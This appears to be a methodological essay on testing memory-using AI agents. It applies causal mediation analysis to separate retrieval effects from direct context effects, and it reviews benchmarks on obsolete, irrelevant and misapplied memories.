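A high relevance score does not show that a record is safe to follow. In a preliminary check on all 684 WebArena tasks, two Qwen models used memories that the system had generated and retrieved itself. Memory changed the smaller model's success rate by −1.9 points and the larger model's by +1.7. With a higher relevance threshold, the changes were −2.3 and −1.7. Neither later figure is clearly different from zero, so the check doesn't show that the stricter filter did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The conflicting advice about product reviews would pass most relevance filters because it is about posting a product review.

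### Exchanging one record for another

A shift in retrieval context often replaces one record with another, as when note 3 takes the place of note 2 in the refund case. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of replacement in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using questions about invented facts. The model receives numbered statements and an instruction that a higher-numbered statement replaces an earlier one about the same fact. If one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the right answer is Thomas Kyd.

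For 74 questions, they built two prompts with four statements each:

- Prompt A contains the latest statement and three unrelated ones.
- Prompt B contains the latest statement, the obsolete one and two of the same unrelated ones.

The two prompts differ in only one statement and are almost exactly the same length. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly with prompt A but only 44.6% with prompt B. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%. Across both models, 50 answers changed from right to wrong, and all 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value. Both prompts contained the correct statement, so a test that only checks whether the retriever found the needed record would have passed all 50 cases.

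The size of the effect is probably due in part to what the models learned in training. The obsolete statements often matched real-world knowledge, while the updates contradicted it. For example, one update changed the capital of Australia from Canberra to Oderzo. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore claim only that the models are vulnerable to these particular competitors, and leave open whether being out of date matters by itself. An old note about account 88 might compete less strongly, because a model would have learned nothing about that account in training. The two models are also small, and they were tested on answers rather than actions.

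A second experiment varied the number of tokens available for retrieved statements. Like a limit on the number of records, this budget can affect the answer only through *R*. For each of 100 questions, a keyword retriever selected statements from a store of 455. As the budget rose from 64 to 512 tokens, the average number of retrieved statements grew from about 4 to 34, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%. With a larger store of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

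The latest statement was retrieved every time, so a missing record cannot explain the decline. In the smaller store, any obsolete statement was also retrieved at every budget, so the larger budget added only other statements. These apparently made it harder for the model to pick the right version. This complicates the case for raising *k*, because in a larger store the extra room that lets in the hold would also let in records that make the hold easier to overlook.

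### Records that have no bearing on the task

A record can also change an action when it has nothing to do with the task. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with and without a memory of the user's mistaken belief, for example that the Great Wall is visible from space with the naked eye. With the memory in the prompt, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Because the comparison prompt contained no memory, some of the drop may come from the presence of a memory rather than its content.

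Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* by adding a neutral-memory baseline. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent makes a professional tool call, meaning a request to another program with particular settings. The agent also has five or six memories about the user's private life that reflect a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. It should choose "comprehensive" validation but may choose "quick". The neutral memories were equally long and detailed but did not reflect the trait.

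For each scenario, the researchers first ran the agent without memory. They then counted how many of the important settings changed to a worse value in each memory condition. If *r*<sub>*b*</sub> is the share that changed with the trait memories and *r*<sub>*n*</sub> the share with the neutral ones, the drift is

Δ = *r*<sub>*b*</sub> − *r*<sub>*n*</sub>

Across eight models, *r*<sub>*n*</sub> was 0.05–0.12 and *r*<sub>*b*</sub> was 0.38–0.83. Subtracting *r*<sub>*n*</sub> from *r*<sub>*b*</sub> removes changes that any personal memory would cause, along with much of the ordinary variation between runs. The agents still called the right tool, so a test that compared only tool names would have missed these flips.

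The trait memories might have caused drift partly because they shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To check this, Dabas and colleagues reassigned each set of memories to a different scenario for the same trait, so that the memories shared no words with the request or the settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632, or 85% of its original size, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.430 to 0.177, or 41%. Shared wording, or some other feature of the original pairing, explains more than half of GPT-5.4's drift but little of Gemini's.

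In the main test, the researchers placed all the memories directly in the prompt. The drift persisted when three common memory frameworks stored and retrieved the memories instead. These frameworks often dropped the personal context when they saved a preference, so a habit of skimming novels could become a general preference for speed. The agent then had less information for recognising that the record didn't apply.

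These rates are poor estimates of how often the problem occurs in practice, because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The researchers describe the benchmark as a worst-case test. It shows that irrelevant records can change consequential settings, including in models that were not used in the rewriting.

### Failures in longer work

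Coding agents provide a more natural setting, because their memories come from earlier work on the same software. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent solve a software project's earlier tasks in chronological order while one of five memory systems recorded its experience. They then froze the memory store and ran the agent three times on a later task. Each later task had three kinds of history: related tasks only, related and unrelated tasks, or a longer stretch of the project's development.

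Harm is the share of all pairings between a run without memory and a run with memory in which only the run without memory succeeded. Rescue is the share in which only the run with memory succeeded. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved anyway, adding unrelated history raised average Harm from 2.5% to 3.7%, while Rescue hardly changed, going from 3.4% to 3.2%. The increase in Harm was small and based on few tasks. The two conditions also used different stores, so the increase reflects a change in *M* as well as in what the agent retrieved.

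Harm also includes ordinary variation between runs. If an agent solves a task in two of three runs both with and without memory, two of the nine pairings count as Harm even though memory made no difference overall.

The team took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and read the records of the runs that failed with memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if memory had visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed, and found 115 such failures. The agent ran the 76 tasks 3,420 times in total across the five systems, three kinds of history and three repetitions, so memory visibly caused a failure in about 3% of runs.

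The most common failure was applying an earlier solution to the wrong component or stage, often after the agent had already found the right file. In other cases, the memory relied on assumptions that did not hold for the current task, or the agent extended an old fix further than necessary or kept following the memory after tests had contradicted it. False assumptions were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks, which fits the finding that a record can be relevant and still unsafe to reuse.

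Reading the records shows how memory leads to failure in realistic work, but it is weaker evidence of causation than a controlled exchange of memories. The team did not rerun the 115 failures without the suspect memory, so some of the agents might have made the same mistake anyway. The team could also have missed failures in which memory's influence left no visible trace.

### The errors a changed retrieved set can produce

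A missing record caused the refund agent's mistake in context A. In one family of MemTrapBench tasks, the helpful passage supplies a value that the task requires. Qwen3.5-27B completed 75.5% of these tasks with the passage and 1.8% without it. Xiang and colleagues analysed four earlier memory benchmarks and found that in 47–66% of all cases, the system answered wrongly and evidence was missing. In only 6–14% did it retrieve enough evidence and still answer wrongly. Those benchmarks mostly test recall, so the proportions may differ for agents that carry out tasks.

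An agent can also wrongly apply a record from another setting. The catalogue merge is one example, and Xiang and colleagues describe another in which the agent ignores the detailed requirements of a team report because the user prefers concise writing. Confusing the two clients who each have an account 88 would be a third. In a hospital, the same error could lead an agent to use one patient's details in decisions about another. The record may be accurate in its original setting, so checking whether it is true will not reveal the error.

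An outdated record conflicts with its replacement when both reach the prompt, as Beaumarchais did with Kyd. Suppose the fraud team closes its review and the agent saves a fourth note: "Review closed on account 88, pay refunds as normal." If nobody deletes note 2, the agent may retrieve both notes and have to choose between them, or retrieve only note 2 and have no sign that the review has closed. It may wrongly hold the payment in either case, but better retrieval would have supplied missing information only in the second. A model can also choose an old value when retrieval is perfect, as in the complete histories that Guo and colleagues used.

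These errors can combine. In context A, the offer of free shipping replaced the note about the hold, so the change in action alone doesn't show whether the missing note or the added one caused it. The missing note was probably the cause, because free shipping has no bearing on whether to pay. In the tool-drift scenarios, however, the added record caused the error.

However, a change in the retrieved set often doesn't change the action. If a third context brought notes 2 and 3 into the prompt instead of notes 2 and 1, the refund agent would still see the hold and should still hold the payment. Qwen3-14B still answered 65 of 74 questions correctly despite the obsolete statements. Counting every change in the retrieved set as a failure would therefore produce many false alarms.

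Whether a change is harmless also depends on what the evaluator counts as the action. When given irrelevant memory, the three open models on MemTrapBench took a different path than they did without memory on 65–80% of tasks, but they completed almost the same share of tasks. When an agent handles a refund, the order in which it opens two pages may not matter, but a single click on the payment button does.

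## Defining the effect a test should isolate

Suppose an evaluator runs the fictional refund agent many times in each context. It pays in 90% of runs in context A, the late parcel, and in 10% of runs in context B, the login reset. The hold was missing from the prompt only in A, but the model also read different messages in the two contexts, so the evaluator can't tell from these rates how much of the difference each factor caused.

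The developer needs to know whether the missing note or the messages caused the payments, because the repairs differ. A better search would prevent the payments if the missing note was the cause, but if the messages were, the agent would keep paying even with a perfect retriever.

An end-to-end comparison can also hide a problem when two effects offset each other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy. Similarly, an angry message that mentions fraud could help the retriever find the hold while making the model more likely to pay. If the two effects were equally large, the agent would pay as often as before, and the evaluator would not notice the problem until a customer wrote an equally angry message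 without the word "fraud".

### The three effects

Let *R*(*c*′) be the set that the retriever returns in context *c*′. Let *a*(*c*, *R*(*c*′)) be the action the agent takes when the model reads context *c* with that set in its prompt. In ordinary use *c* and *c*′ are the same context. A test can make them differ by giving the model the messages from one context and the records from the other. Since the same prompt can lead to different actions, the test compares probabilities:

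*p*(*c*, *c*′) = Pr[*a*(*c*, *R*(*c*′)) = pay]

The first letter in the brackets is the context the model reads, and the second is the context in which the retriever searched. For a change from B to A, the effects are:

total effect = *p*(A, A) − *p*(B, B)

retrieval-mediated effect = *p*(B, A) − *p*(B, B)

direct effect = *p*(A, B) − *p*(B, B)

A test isolates the retrieval-mediated effect by changing the records while keeping the messages the same, and the direct effect by changing the messages while keeping the records the same.

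These are Pearl's definitions of the total, natural indirect and natural direct effects. The context is the cause, the action is the outcome, and the retrieved set is the mediator, the variable that carries part of the effect. "Natural" means the mediator takes the value it would have in one of the two contexts. Pearl contrasts this with a controlled direct effect, for which the investigator picks the mediator's value, for example by showing the model notes 2 and 3 in both contexts.

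The indirect effect has no controlled version, because the model reacts to the messages whichever records it is given. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the evaluator has to keep the messages fixed and swap in the records that the agent would have retrieved in the other context.

If a language model writes the search query, one context can produce several retrieved sets. Pearl's formula for a simple case like this one, where nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome, handles that with a weighted average:

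direct effect = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> [Pr(pay | A, *r*) − Pr(pay | B, *r*)] · Pr(*r* | B)

The evaluator compares the two contexts for each set *r* that searches in B return and weights each comparison by how often that set comes up. One saved search per context is not enough for such an agent.

The outcome should be a particular action, such as paying, rather than "an error". In the refund case the two are equivalent, because holding the refund is right in both contexts. But if the fraud review had closed in one context, the agent could pay in both and be wrong in only one. Subtracting the error rates would then suggest an effect on behaviour, even though the agent acted the same way in both.

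### The crossed test

A crossed test covers all four combinations of context and search results. The evaluator first runs the search in each context and saves the results. If both searches return the same records in the same order, retrieval cannot explain the flip and the test can stop. Otherwise the evaluator builds a prompt for each combination, two of which pair a context with the other context's results, and runs each prompt many times. The agent must not search again during these runs, because a new search would undo the swap.

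Suppose the refund agent pays at these rates:

| | With A's notes (1 and 3) | With B's notes (2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads context A (late parcel) | 90% | 12% |
| Model reads context B (login reset) | 80% | 10% |

The total effect is 90 − 10 = 80 points. One way to divide it is to change the notes first and the messages second. Replacing B's notes with A's raises the rate from 10% to 80%, and then replacing B's messages with A's raises it to 90%. Retrieval, measured in context B, therefore accounts for 70 points and the direct effect for 10.

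The evaluator can also change the messages first. With B's notes still in the prompt, switching to A's messages raises the rate from 10% to 12%, and then switching to A's notes raises it to 90%. In this order, the direct effect of the messages accounts for 2 points and retrieval, measured with A's messages in place, accounts for 78.

Both splits add up to 80, and they differ because the messages matter more when the hold is missing. They add 10 points with A's notes in the prompt but only 2 with B's. The difference is the interaction:

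90 − 12 − 80 + 10 = 8 points

This is plausible for the refund agent. Note 1 is an instruction to pay refunds for late parcels at once, and the messages in A are about a late parcel, so the note and the messages reinforce each other. When note 2 is also in the prompt, the hold overrides them both. To judge whether 8 points is more than chance, the evaluator needs a significance test and the repeat-run baseline, which is how often the action changes when the evaluator reruns an identical case.

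Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of going from B to A equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect is 70, and switching from A's messages back to B's while keeping A's notes changes the rate by −10, so the total is 70 − (−10) = 80. Adding the indirect and direct effects of the same change gives 70 + 2 = 72, which leaves out the interaction. The plain sum works in linear models, where a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects.

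The gap between the splits can be much larger than 8 points. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. Suppose an agent similarly paid only when the late-parcel messages and A's notes were both in its prompt. Its payment rate would be 100% in that cell and 0% in the other three. Measured in context B, retrieval would account for nothing and the direct effect for all 100 points. Measured in context A, it would be the other way round. An evaluator who reported only one split would give the developer an incomplete account that depended on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

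The terms used in the literature make this easy to get wrong. The four rates fit the equation

rate = 10 + 2*x* + 70*r* + 8*xr*

where *x* is 1 if the model reads context A and *r* is 1 if it has A's notes. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the 70. In *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the natural indirect effect includes the interaction term, which makes it 78. That chapter traces the quantity to Robins and Greenland, who called it the total indirect effect. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) also defines the natural indirect effect with the cause switched on, which here means reading context A. A bare statement that "the indirect effect was 70 points" is therefore ambiguous, and the safest course is to print all four rates.

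If A and B differ only in a setting that the model never sees, such as a filter or a record limit, both rows of the table contain the same prompts. Two conditions are then enough, because an end-to-end comparison measures only the retrieval-mediated effect.

### What earlier experiments compared

Most published experiments fill in part of such a table. Chen, Bai and Yuille compared cells within one row by giving web agents different memory passages for the same task. *MemHarness* (2026) compares cells within one column. It keeps a retrieved memory fixed and uses a language model to change one fact in the agent's current observation, so that the memory no longer applies. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect false memories, placing the same memory before an original query and an altered one. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM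 Agent Memory* (2026) reports a fully crossed experiment that combines three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. This can show which component matters more for performance, but it doesn't separate the two effects of a change in context.

In document question answering, Perçin and colleagues came closest. They altered the questions while giving the models only the correct documents, which measures a controlled direct effect. They also ran the whole system, retriever included, and correlated the changes in its answers with the changes in each part. In one pairing of retriever and model, redundant detail in a question produced these correlations:

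| Question set | Retrieval and final answers | Answers with correct documents and final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.05 | 0.35 |

This fits the earlier sign that such wording did more harm to the biomedical answers directly than through retrieval. But all four correlations are weak, and a correlation doesn't measure how many points of accuracy were lost through each route. To measure that, the researchers would have had to give the model the original question with the documents retrieved for the altered one, and the altered question with the documents retrieved for the original.

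### Pairings that never arise in use

In ordinary use, the refund agent never reads the late-parcel messages alongside B's notes, so one could object that the 12% and the 80% don't measure anything real.

In medicine this objection has practical consequences. To measure a drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug while holding their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, points out that this would require testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) shows that ordinary randomised studies can identify the total effect but not the natural direct and indirect effects, because those depend on outcomes that nobody observes. Researchers then have to rely on further assumptions or settle for bounds.

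An evaluator can run the missing combination on a software agent. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did this in ATLAS, a question-answering model that reads retrieved documents. They ran the model on one input and saved part of its internal state, then ran it on another input with the saved state put back in. Their mediator was an internal representation, but the procedure is the same for a set of records, and saving a few notes is easier than saving activations.

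The objection also concerns meaning, and Pearl answers that part with decisions someone might face. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. A manufacturer who plans to eliminate this side effect wants to know whether the drug would still work. The natural direct effect measures how well it would, although no patient has yet taken the improved drug.

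The swapped cells of the refund table are forecasts of the same sort. If the developer stopped the late-parcel messages from influencing the search, the agent in context A would retrieve B's notes, and the predicted rate of wrong payments would fall from 90% to 12%, a drop of 78 points. If the developer instead hid those messages from the model but still used them in the search, the predicted rate would be 80%, a drop of 10 points. Doing both would lower the rate by 80 points. The forecasts apply only if the repaired system produces the exact prompts tested. A new retriever might find the hold but also bring in a distracting record.

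*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) similarly argues that, in language models generally, the mediator is a promising place to intervene when the direct effect is small. The refund agent's direct effect is small in both splits, so the retriever is the obvious thing to fix.

Some pairings are too unrealistic to base a forecast on. If A and B belong to different client companies, a swap puts one company's notes into the other's conversation. A record might also refer to "the order above" when no order appears there. The model may then react to the mismatch, and the evaluator would mistake that reaction for an effect of the memories.

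Each split uses only one swapped cell. The 70 and 10 depend on B's messages with A's notes, and the 78 and 2 depend on A's messages with B's notes. If one pairing makes no sense, the other split is still valid. The evaluator can also look for a natural version of the swap. For example, rewording the request in context A as "refund account 88" might make the retriever return the hold while the late-parcel messages stay in place. If the agent then paid in about 12% of runs, that would be good evidence that the artificial pairing had not distorted its behaviour.

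### The diver experiment

In the best-known crossed experiment on memory and context, Godden and Baddeley (1975) had divers learn lists of words on land or underwater and recall them four minutes later in either place. Every diver did all four combinations. Divers recalled far more words when they learned and recalled them in the same environment.

The result is much less secure than its place in textbooks suggests. *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (Murre, 2021) repeated the experiment with 16 divers and found no advantage for matching environments. They recalled words learned on land about equally well in both places, and words learned underwater better on land. Two months later, *Addendum to: Murre (2021)* (Murre, 2022) reported a corrected analysis that did find a statistically significant interaction between the learning and recall environments (*p*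 = 0.017). But the pattern still differed from the original, and Murre still counts the replication as a failure.

The original divers mostly worked in cold open water at about 7 metres over four days. A television crew filmed Murre's divers in a heated pool 1.8 metres deep, where they did everything in about an hour and a half. According to Murre, context-dependent recall is well established but often weak, with an average difference of around a quarter of a standard deviation. Sixteen people are too few to detect an effect that small reliably.

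Only the layout of Godden and Baddeley's experiment is a useful precedent for agents, and it differs from the refund test in one respect. The experiment crossed the place of learning with the place of recall, so its finding was the interaction between the two. In the refund test nothing new is learned, and the retrieval-mediated effect is the difference between columns.

Being underwater may affect which words come to mind, but it also affects how well a diver can concentrate and write on a plastic pad. A psychologist can't separate these effects, because that would require giving a submerged diver the memories that the same diver would have had on land. An evaluator can make the equivalent swap with an agent. Murre also suspected that lists learned earlier in the session interfered with later ones. Running an agent from a read-only snapshot of its memory store prevents this kind of interference,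 because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

### What a single record contributes

The crossed test swaps whole retrieved sets. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, also treat retrieval as a mediator but study one record at a time. They wanted to know which memories a system can safely delete, so they needed to measure how much each memory improves the answers.

In their model the retriever selects *R* from the store for a query *q*, and the language model answers from *R* and *q*. Since a stored memory can act only through *R*, they prove that the usefulness *U* of keeping a memory *m* in the store is a product:

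*U*(*m* | *q*, *c*) = Pr(*m* ∈ *R* | *q*, *c*) · *U*<sub>*R*</sub>(*m* | *q*, *c*)

The first factor is the chance that the retriever returns the memory. The second is the memory's usefulness once retrieved, meaning how much better the expected answer is with the memory in the prompt than without it. Inserting a memory replaces the lowest-ranked one, and removing a memory adds the next one in the ranking, so that the number of records stays constant.

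Applied to note 2, this gives the same numbers as the crossed test. In context A, inserting note 2 replaces note 3, so the model sees the same notes as in B, but in a different order, which can matter to some models. The rate of correct holds rises from 10% to 88%, so note 2's usefulness once retrieved is 78 points. In context B, removing note 2 puts note 3 in its place, and the rate falls from 90% to 20%, so note 2's usefulness once retrieved is 70 points. Note 2's chance of retrieval is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the usefulness of keeping it in the store is 0 × 78 = 0 points in A and 1 × 70 = 70 points in B.

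An evaluator who deletes note 2 from the store and reruns context A will therefore see no change, because the note was never in the prompt. Concluding that the note makes no difference in this situation would be wrong by 78 points. Behnam and Wang prove that if the retriever never returns a record, adding or deleting it while the rest of the store stays fixed cannot reveal its usefulness, however many times one repeats the experiment. The result can't distinguish an untested record from a useless one, since both produce an estimate of zero.

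Removing other records at random could bring the missing one into the prompt. This would work quickly with three notes and two places, but it hardly ever works in a realistic store. Behnam and Wang describe a memory at rank 23 when the prompt has six places. For it to enter the prompt, random removal would have to drop at least 17 of the 22 memories above it at once. If each has a 10% chance of removal, the probability is below one in a hundred million.

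### How often the retriever never returns a needed memory

They tested this on questions about long conversations, with the retriever returning up to six memories per question. For each question, they removed memories at random many times and recorded whether the retriever ever returned the ones that the benchmark marks as required:

| Benchmark | Average memories in store | Required memories | Never retrieved |
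|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 487 | 113 | 54% |
| LoCoMo | 588 | 359 | 67% |

For LoCoMo, a memory counts once for each question that requires it. On LongMemEval, the retriever never returned 61 of the 113 memories and returned 37 of them in more than 80% of draws. Only 9 were clearly in between.

These figures show that a test that edits the store would reveal nothing about more than half of the records that matter. They don't show how often a shift in context hides a record, because the question stayed the same throughout. The LongMemEval questions were also hard, and each needed several separate memories.

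The remedy is to intervene on which memories enter the prompt. Behnam and Wang let the retriever fill four of the prompt's six memory slots and filled the other two with memories drawn at random from a pool of about 32. Over 90 runs per question, this random draw selected each pool memory five or six times. A memory's estimated usefulness is the average score of the answers with it in the prompt minus the average score without it.

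One question was which streaming service the user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and a required memory that mentioned it ranked 23rd of 458. In 90 runs with random deletions, the retrieved set never changed, so the estimated effect and its standard error were both zero. Six forced appearances of the memory in the prompt gave an estimate of +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

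The estimates were tested on LongMemEval for how well they separated required memories from others, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen required memory gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen other one (0.5 is chance). Randomly deleting memories from the store scored 0.54, and randomly assigning places in the prompt scored 0.66. For memories that the retriever returned in at least 80% of draws, the two methods were practically equal (0.655 and 0.658), so the whole gain came from memories retrieved less often, which the deletions had never really tested.

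An AUC of 0.66 is still modest. One reason may be that a required memory is not always useful by itself. For example, one question asked for the total hours spent gaming, and the answer was 140. A required memory that reported 10 hours for one game had an estimated usefulness of −0.26. When it appeared without the others, the model tended to answer 10. More generally, the share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until every required memory was in the prompt, then jumped to 0.73, so testing records one at a time can mislead here too.

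The pool also makes the result look better than it would be in practice. Behnam and Wang knew which memories were required and put them all in, whereas the three practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of the required memories. An evaluator who writes the test cases doesn't have this problem, because they know which record to insert, such as note 2 in the refund case.

They also replayed LongMemEval conversations through Mem0, a commercially used memory system, which ended up with an average of 291 memories per store. Mem0 would have had to return 138 memories per search to recover half of the required memories it had missed, and 286, nearly the whole store, to recover 90%. The missed memories ranked from 15th to 296th, but their similarity scores were between 0.45 and 0.60, so the scores barely separated required memories from the rest. A slightly higher limit would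 be enough to retrieve note 2, but it would have retrieved few of these missed memories.

### When the model reads more than the query

In Behnam and Wang's equations, the context affects the answer only through the query and the retrieved set. The wider context *c* influences what the system stores or forgets, but the language model never receives it. To ensure this in their experiments, they built every prompt from only the retrieved memories and the question. Their software's default prompt also included the question's type and date, which they acknowledge would have made the context a direct cause of the answer.

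Most agents are closer to the default prompt than to the experiments, because the model sees the context directly as well as the retrieved memories. The refund agent's model reads the recent messages, and a coding agent's model reads test results and its own earlier edits. The equations therefore need a direct link from context to action, as in *a* ~ π(*a* | *c*, *R*). The product formula still holds, because it compares the same context with and without one memory. But it does not measure how much of a change in behavior between two contexts comes from the new messages, so the evaluator also needs the crossed test.

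Further links may be necessary, depending on what else is in the prompt:

- **The search query.** If the model writes its own query, the query usually stays in the prompt above the results. Swapping only the results isolates the effect of the records, but can leave a search for "late parcel policy" above a note about fraud. Swapping the query and the results together looks more natural, but it also measures the effect of rereading a different query. The evaluator has to choose one and say which.
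- **Memories that bypass the search.** Some systems put a user profile or a list of memory files into every prompt. If the profile mentions the fraud review, the agent can hold the payment without retrieving note 2. The profile should be identical in all four conditions.
- **Earlier steps.** If the agent retrieves repeatedly, the notes from one step shape an action that becomes part of the context at the next. The simplest solution is to save the conversation up to the moment before the payment decision and cross only that step. To study a whole task, the evaluator has to replace the results of every search, and later searches may have no counterpart in the other context once the two runs have diverged.

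## Writing the test cases

A crossed test is only as good as the context pair it starts from. A workable order for writing one is:

1. Choose a decision that ends in an action a program can check.
2. Write the memory store, including the needed record and others that compete with it.
3. Write the two contexts.
4. Write down the right action in each context and the reason for it.
5. Run only the search in both contexts and confirm that the retrieved sets differ.

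The agent acts only after step 5, because an evaluator who has already watched it pay may find reasons why paying was acceptable, or may drop the pairs that produced no interesting behaviour.

### The decision and the store

The refund decision suits a test because it ends in a tool call. The agent either calls a payment program with an account number and an amount, or places a hold, and a few lines of code can check which it did. If the decision ended in a written reply, someone would have to judge the reply, and their mistakes would affect the results.

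To create the test cases in *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first had a language model build a complete tool call from facts in a user's conversation history. A second model then wrote a request that needed this call but left out the values in the history. For example, an agent can fulfill the request "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier" only if it retrieves the $500 budget from memory.

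The request must not reveal what is in memory. Shen and colleagues rejected a request to fly to Seattle when the stored fact was that the user wanted to visit Seattle, and one for an account that "ends in 9920" when the stored ID was AX-9920. Simple text matching can't catch every leak. For example, a request for a place that serves pasta and pizza reveals a preference for Italian food without using the word "Italian". To catch such cases, the team showed a model only the request and the tool's description, and discarded the request if the model could work out the call. Experts judged that 91.3% of 200 sampled requests depended on memory, so some leaks got past this filter. In the refund case, "refund account 88 once the review is done" would be a leak, because the agent could hold the payment without note 2.

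Testing the problem takes more than the three notes used to explain it. A realistic store also contains near misses, such as a hold on account 38 or a general note about how fraud reviews work. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an established memory competes with a legitimate update and a later distractor.

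Whoever writes the records should not see the test contexts, or the wording of the records may drift towards that of the query. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a record of a past web page visit helped a model answer later questions, and the program that wrote the records never saw those questions. An evaluator can keep the records separate from the tests in the same way by running old conversations through the agent's own memory-writing process and then taking a read-only snapshot of the memory.

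### Two kinds of context pair

In a same-action pair, the right action is the same in both contexts, so a flip is a fault. Contexts A (the late parcel) and B (the login reset) form such a pair. A changed-action pair tests whether the agent flips when the right action differs, and failing to do so is a fault. For example, context C contains B's messages plus one from the fraud team saying that the review of account 88 has closed, so the agent should hold in B and pay in C.

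Suppose the retriever returns note 2 in B and C but misses it in A. Four simple agents would do as follows:

| Agent | A and B (hold, hold) | B and C (hold, pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds every refund | Right in both | Wrong in C |
| Pays every refund | Wrong in both, no flip | Wrong in B |
| Holds whenever it sees note 2, otherwise pays | Wrong in A | Wrong in C |
| Holds if it sees note 2 and the review is still open, otherwise pays | Wrong in A | Right in both |

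The first two agents ignore memory, but neither flips between A and B, so both would get a perfect score on a suite that contained only same-action pairs and counted only flips. If the suite also checked whether each action was right, the agent that always pays would fail, but the agent that always holds would still pass. Both agents fail the changed-action pair. The last agent fails only in A, where the retriever did not supply the note.

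Note 2 is in the prompt in both B and C, so an error in either comes from how the model uses the note. A changed-action pair tests retrieval only if the right actions differ because of something in memory. For example, the evaluator could ask for a refund on account 88 in one context and on account 12, which has no hold, in the other. An agent whose search misses note 2 would then pay both refunds.

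Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built 1,227 changed-action pairs. Each pair keeps a user's preference and request fixed and changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. Their main score is

Δ = (rate of use where the preference fits) − (rate of use where it doesn't)

Δ measures how much more often an assistant uses the preference where it fits than where it doesn't, so an assistant that always or never uses it scores zero. When models chose from four prepared replies, Claude Opus 5 used the preference in 76.4% of the situations where it fitted and 11.5% of those where it didn't, for a Δ of 64.9 percentage points.

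The models did much worse when they wrote their own answers. The eight models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6–18.3%. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Opus 5 picked the house coffee when given a list of replies, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The two tests use different scoring rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the example is a good reason to let the refund agent act with its real tools instead of asking it to choose between "pay" and "hold".

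A suite with only one kind of pair can make a harmful fix look effective. Xiang and colleagues tested an instruction to use memory only when appropriate. When a memory conflicted with verified evidence, the instruction improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results by 31.6% if the model had the full conversation history. But when the model should have used the memory to personalise its answer, performance fell by 13–21% across the settings they tested.

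### Fixing the right action

Xiang and colleagues decided what role the memory should play in each case, then fixed both the right answer and the answer a misled model would give. The same practice helps with the refund case. If the evaluator specifies in advance that the expected error in context A is a payment, they can tell it apart from an unexpected outcome, such as the agent asking a manager. The evaluator also needs to decide in advance whether asking a manager counts as holding.

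The people who decide which action is right should not see what the agent did. *PReMind* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for an assistant that combines images with personal facts. Some of its cases share a scene but differ in the decisive personal fact. For example, a person has collapsed, and the memory records low blood pressure in one case and a home defibrillator in the other. Judges who had not seen any model's answers found that the personal fact should change the action in 92.9% of the sampled cases. In the other cases, a model that gave the same advice both times may have been right.

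Agreement figures apply only to the cases that the annotators judged. Two annotators agreed on 99.25% of their judgements about when a preference applied in 200 PairPref pairs, but those pairs were a revised sample, separate from the collection that Lu and colleagues used to test the models.

The login reset in context B could lead a careful agent to hold the refund even without note 2, because someone who has taken over an account may reset the login before asking for money. Holding would still be the right action. In the invented results of the crossed test, the agent that had only notes 1 and 3 paid in 90% of runs when it read about the parcel and 80% when it read about the login, and the agent's suspicion of the reset could explain that gap. A question about the language of a newsletter would be a safer choice for context B, provided the retriever still returns note 2.

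### Confirming that the retrieved sets differ

The evaluator now runs the search in each context and saves the returned records with their order and scores. The two searches should differ in whether they return the needed record, since a pair in which both return note 2 is a weak test for the error of interest.

If the agent's model writes the search query, the model has to run for this step, but the evaluator can stop it before it acts. Repeating the step several times shows whether the difference between the sets is stable. If the needed record appears in half of the searches on both sides of a pair, chance affects retrieval more than the context does.

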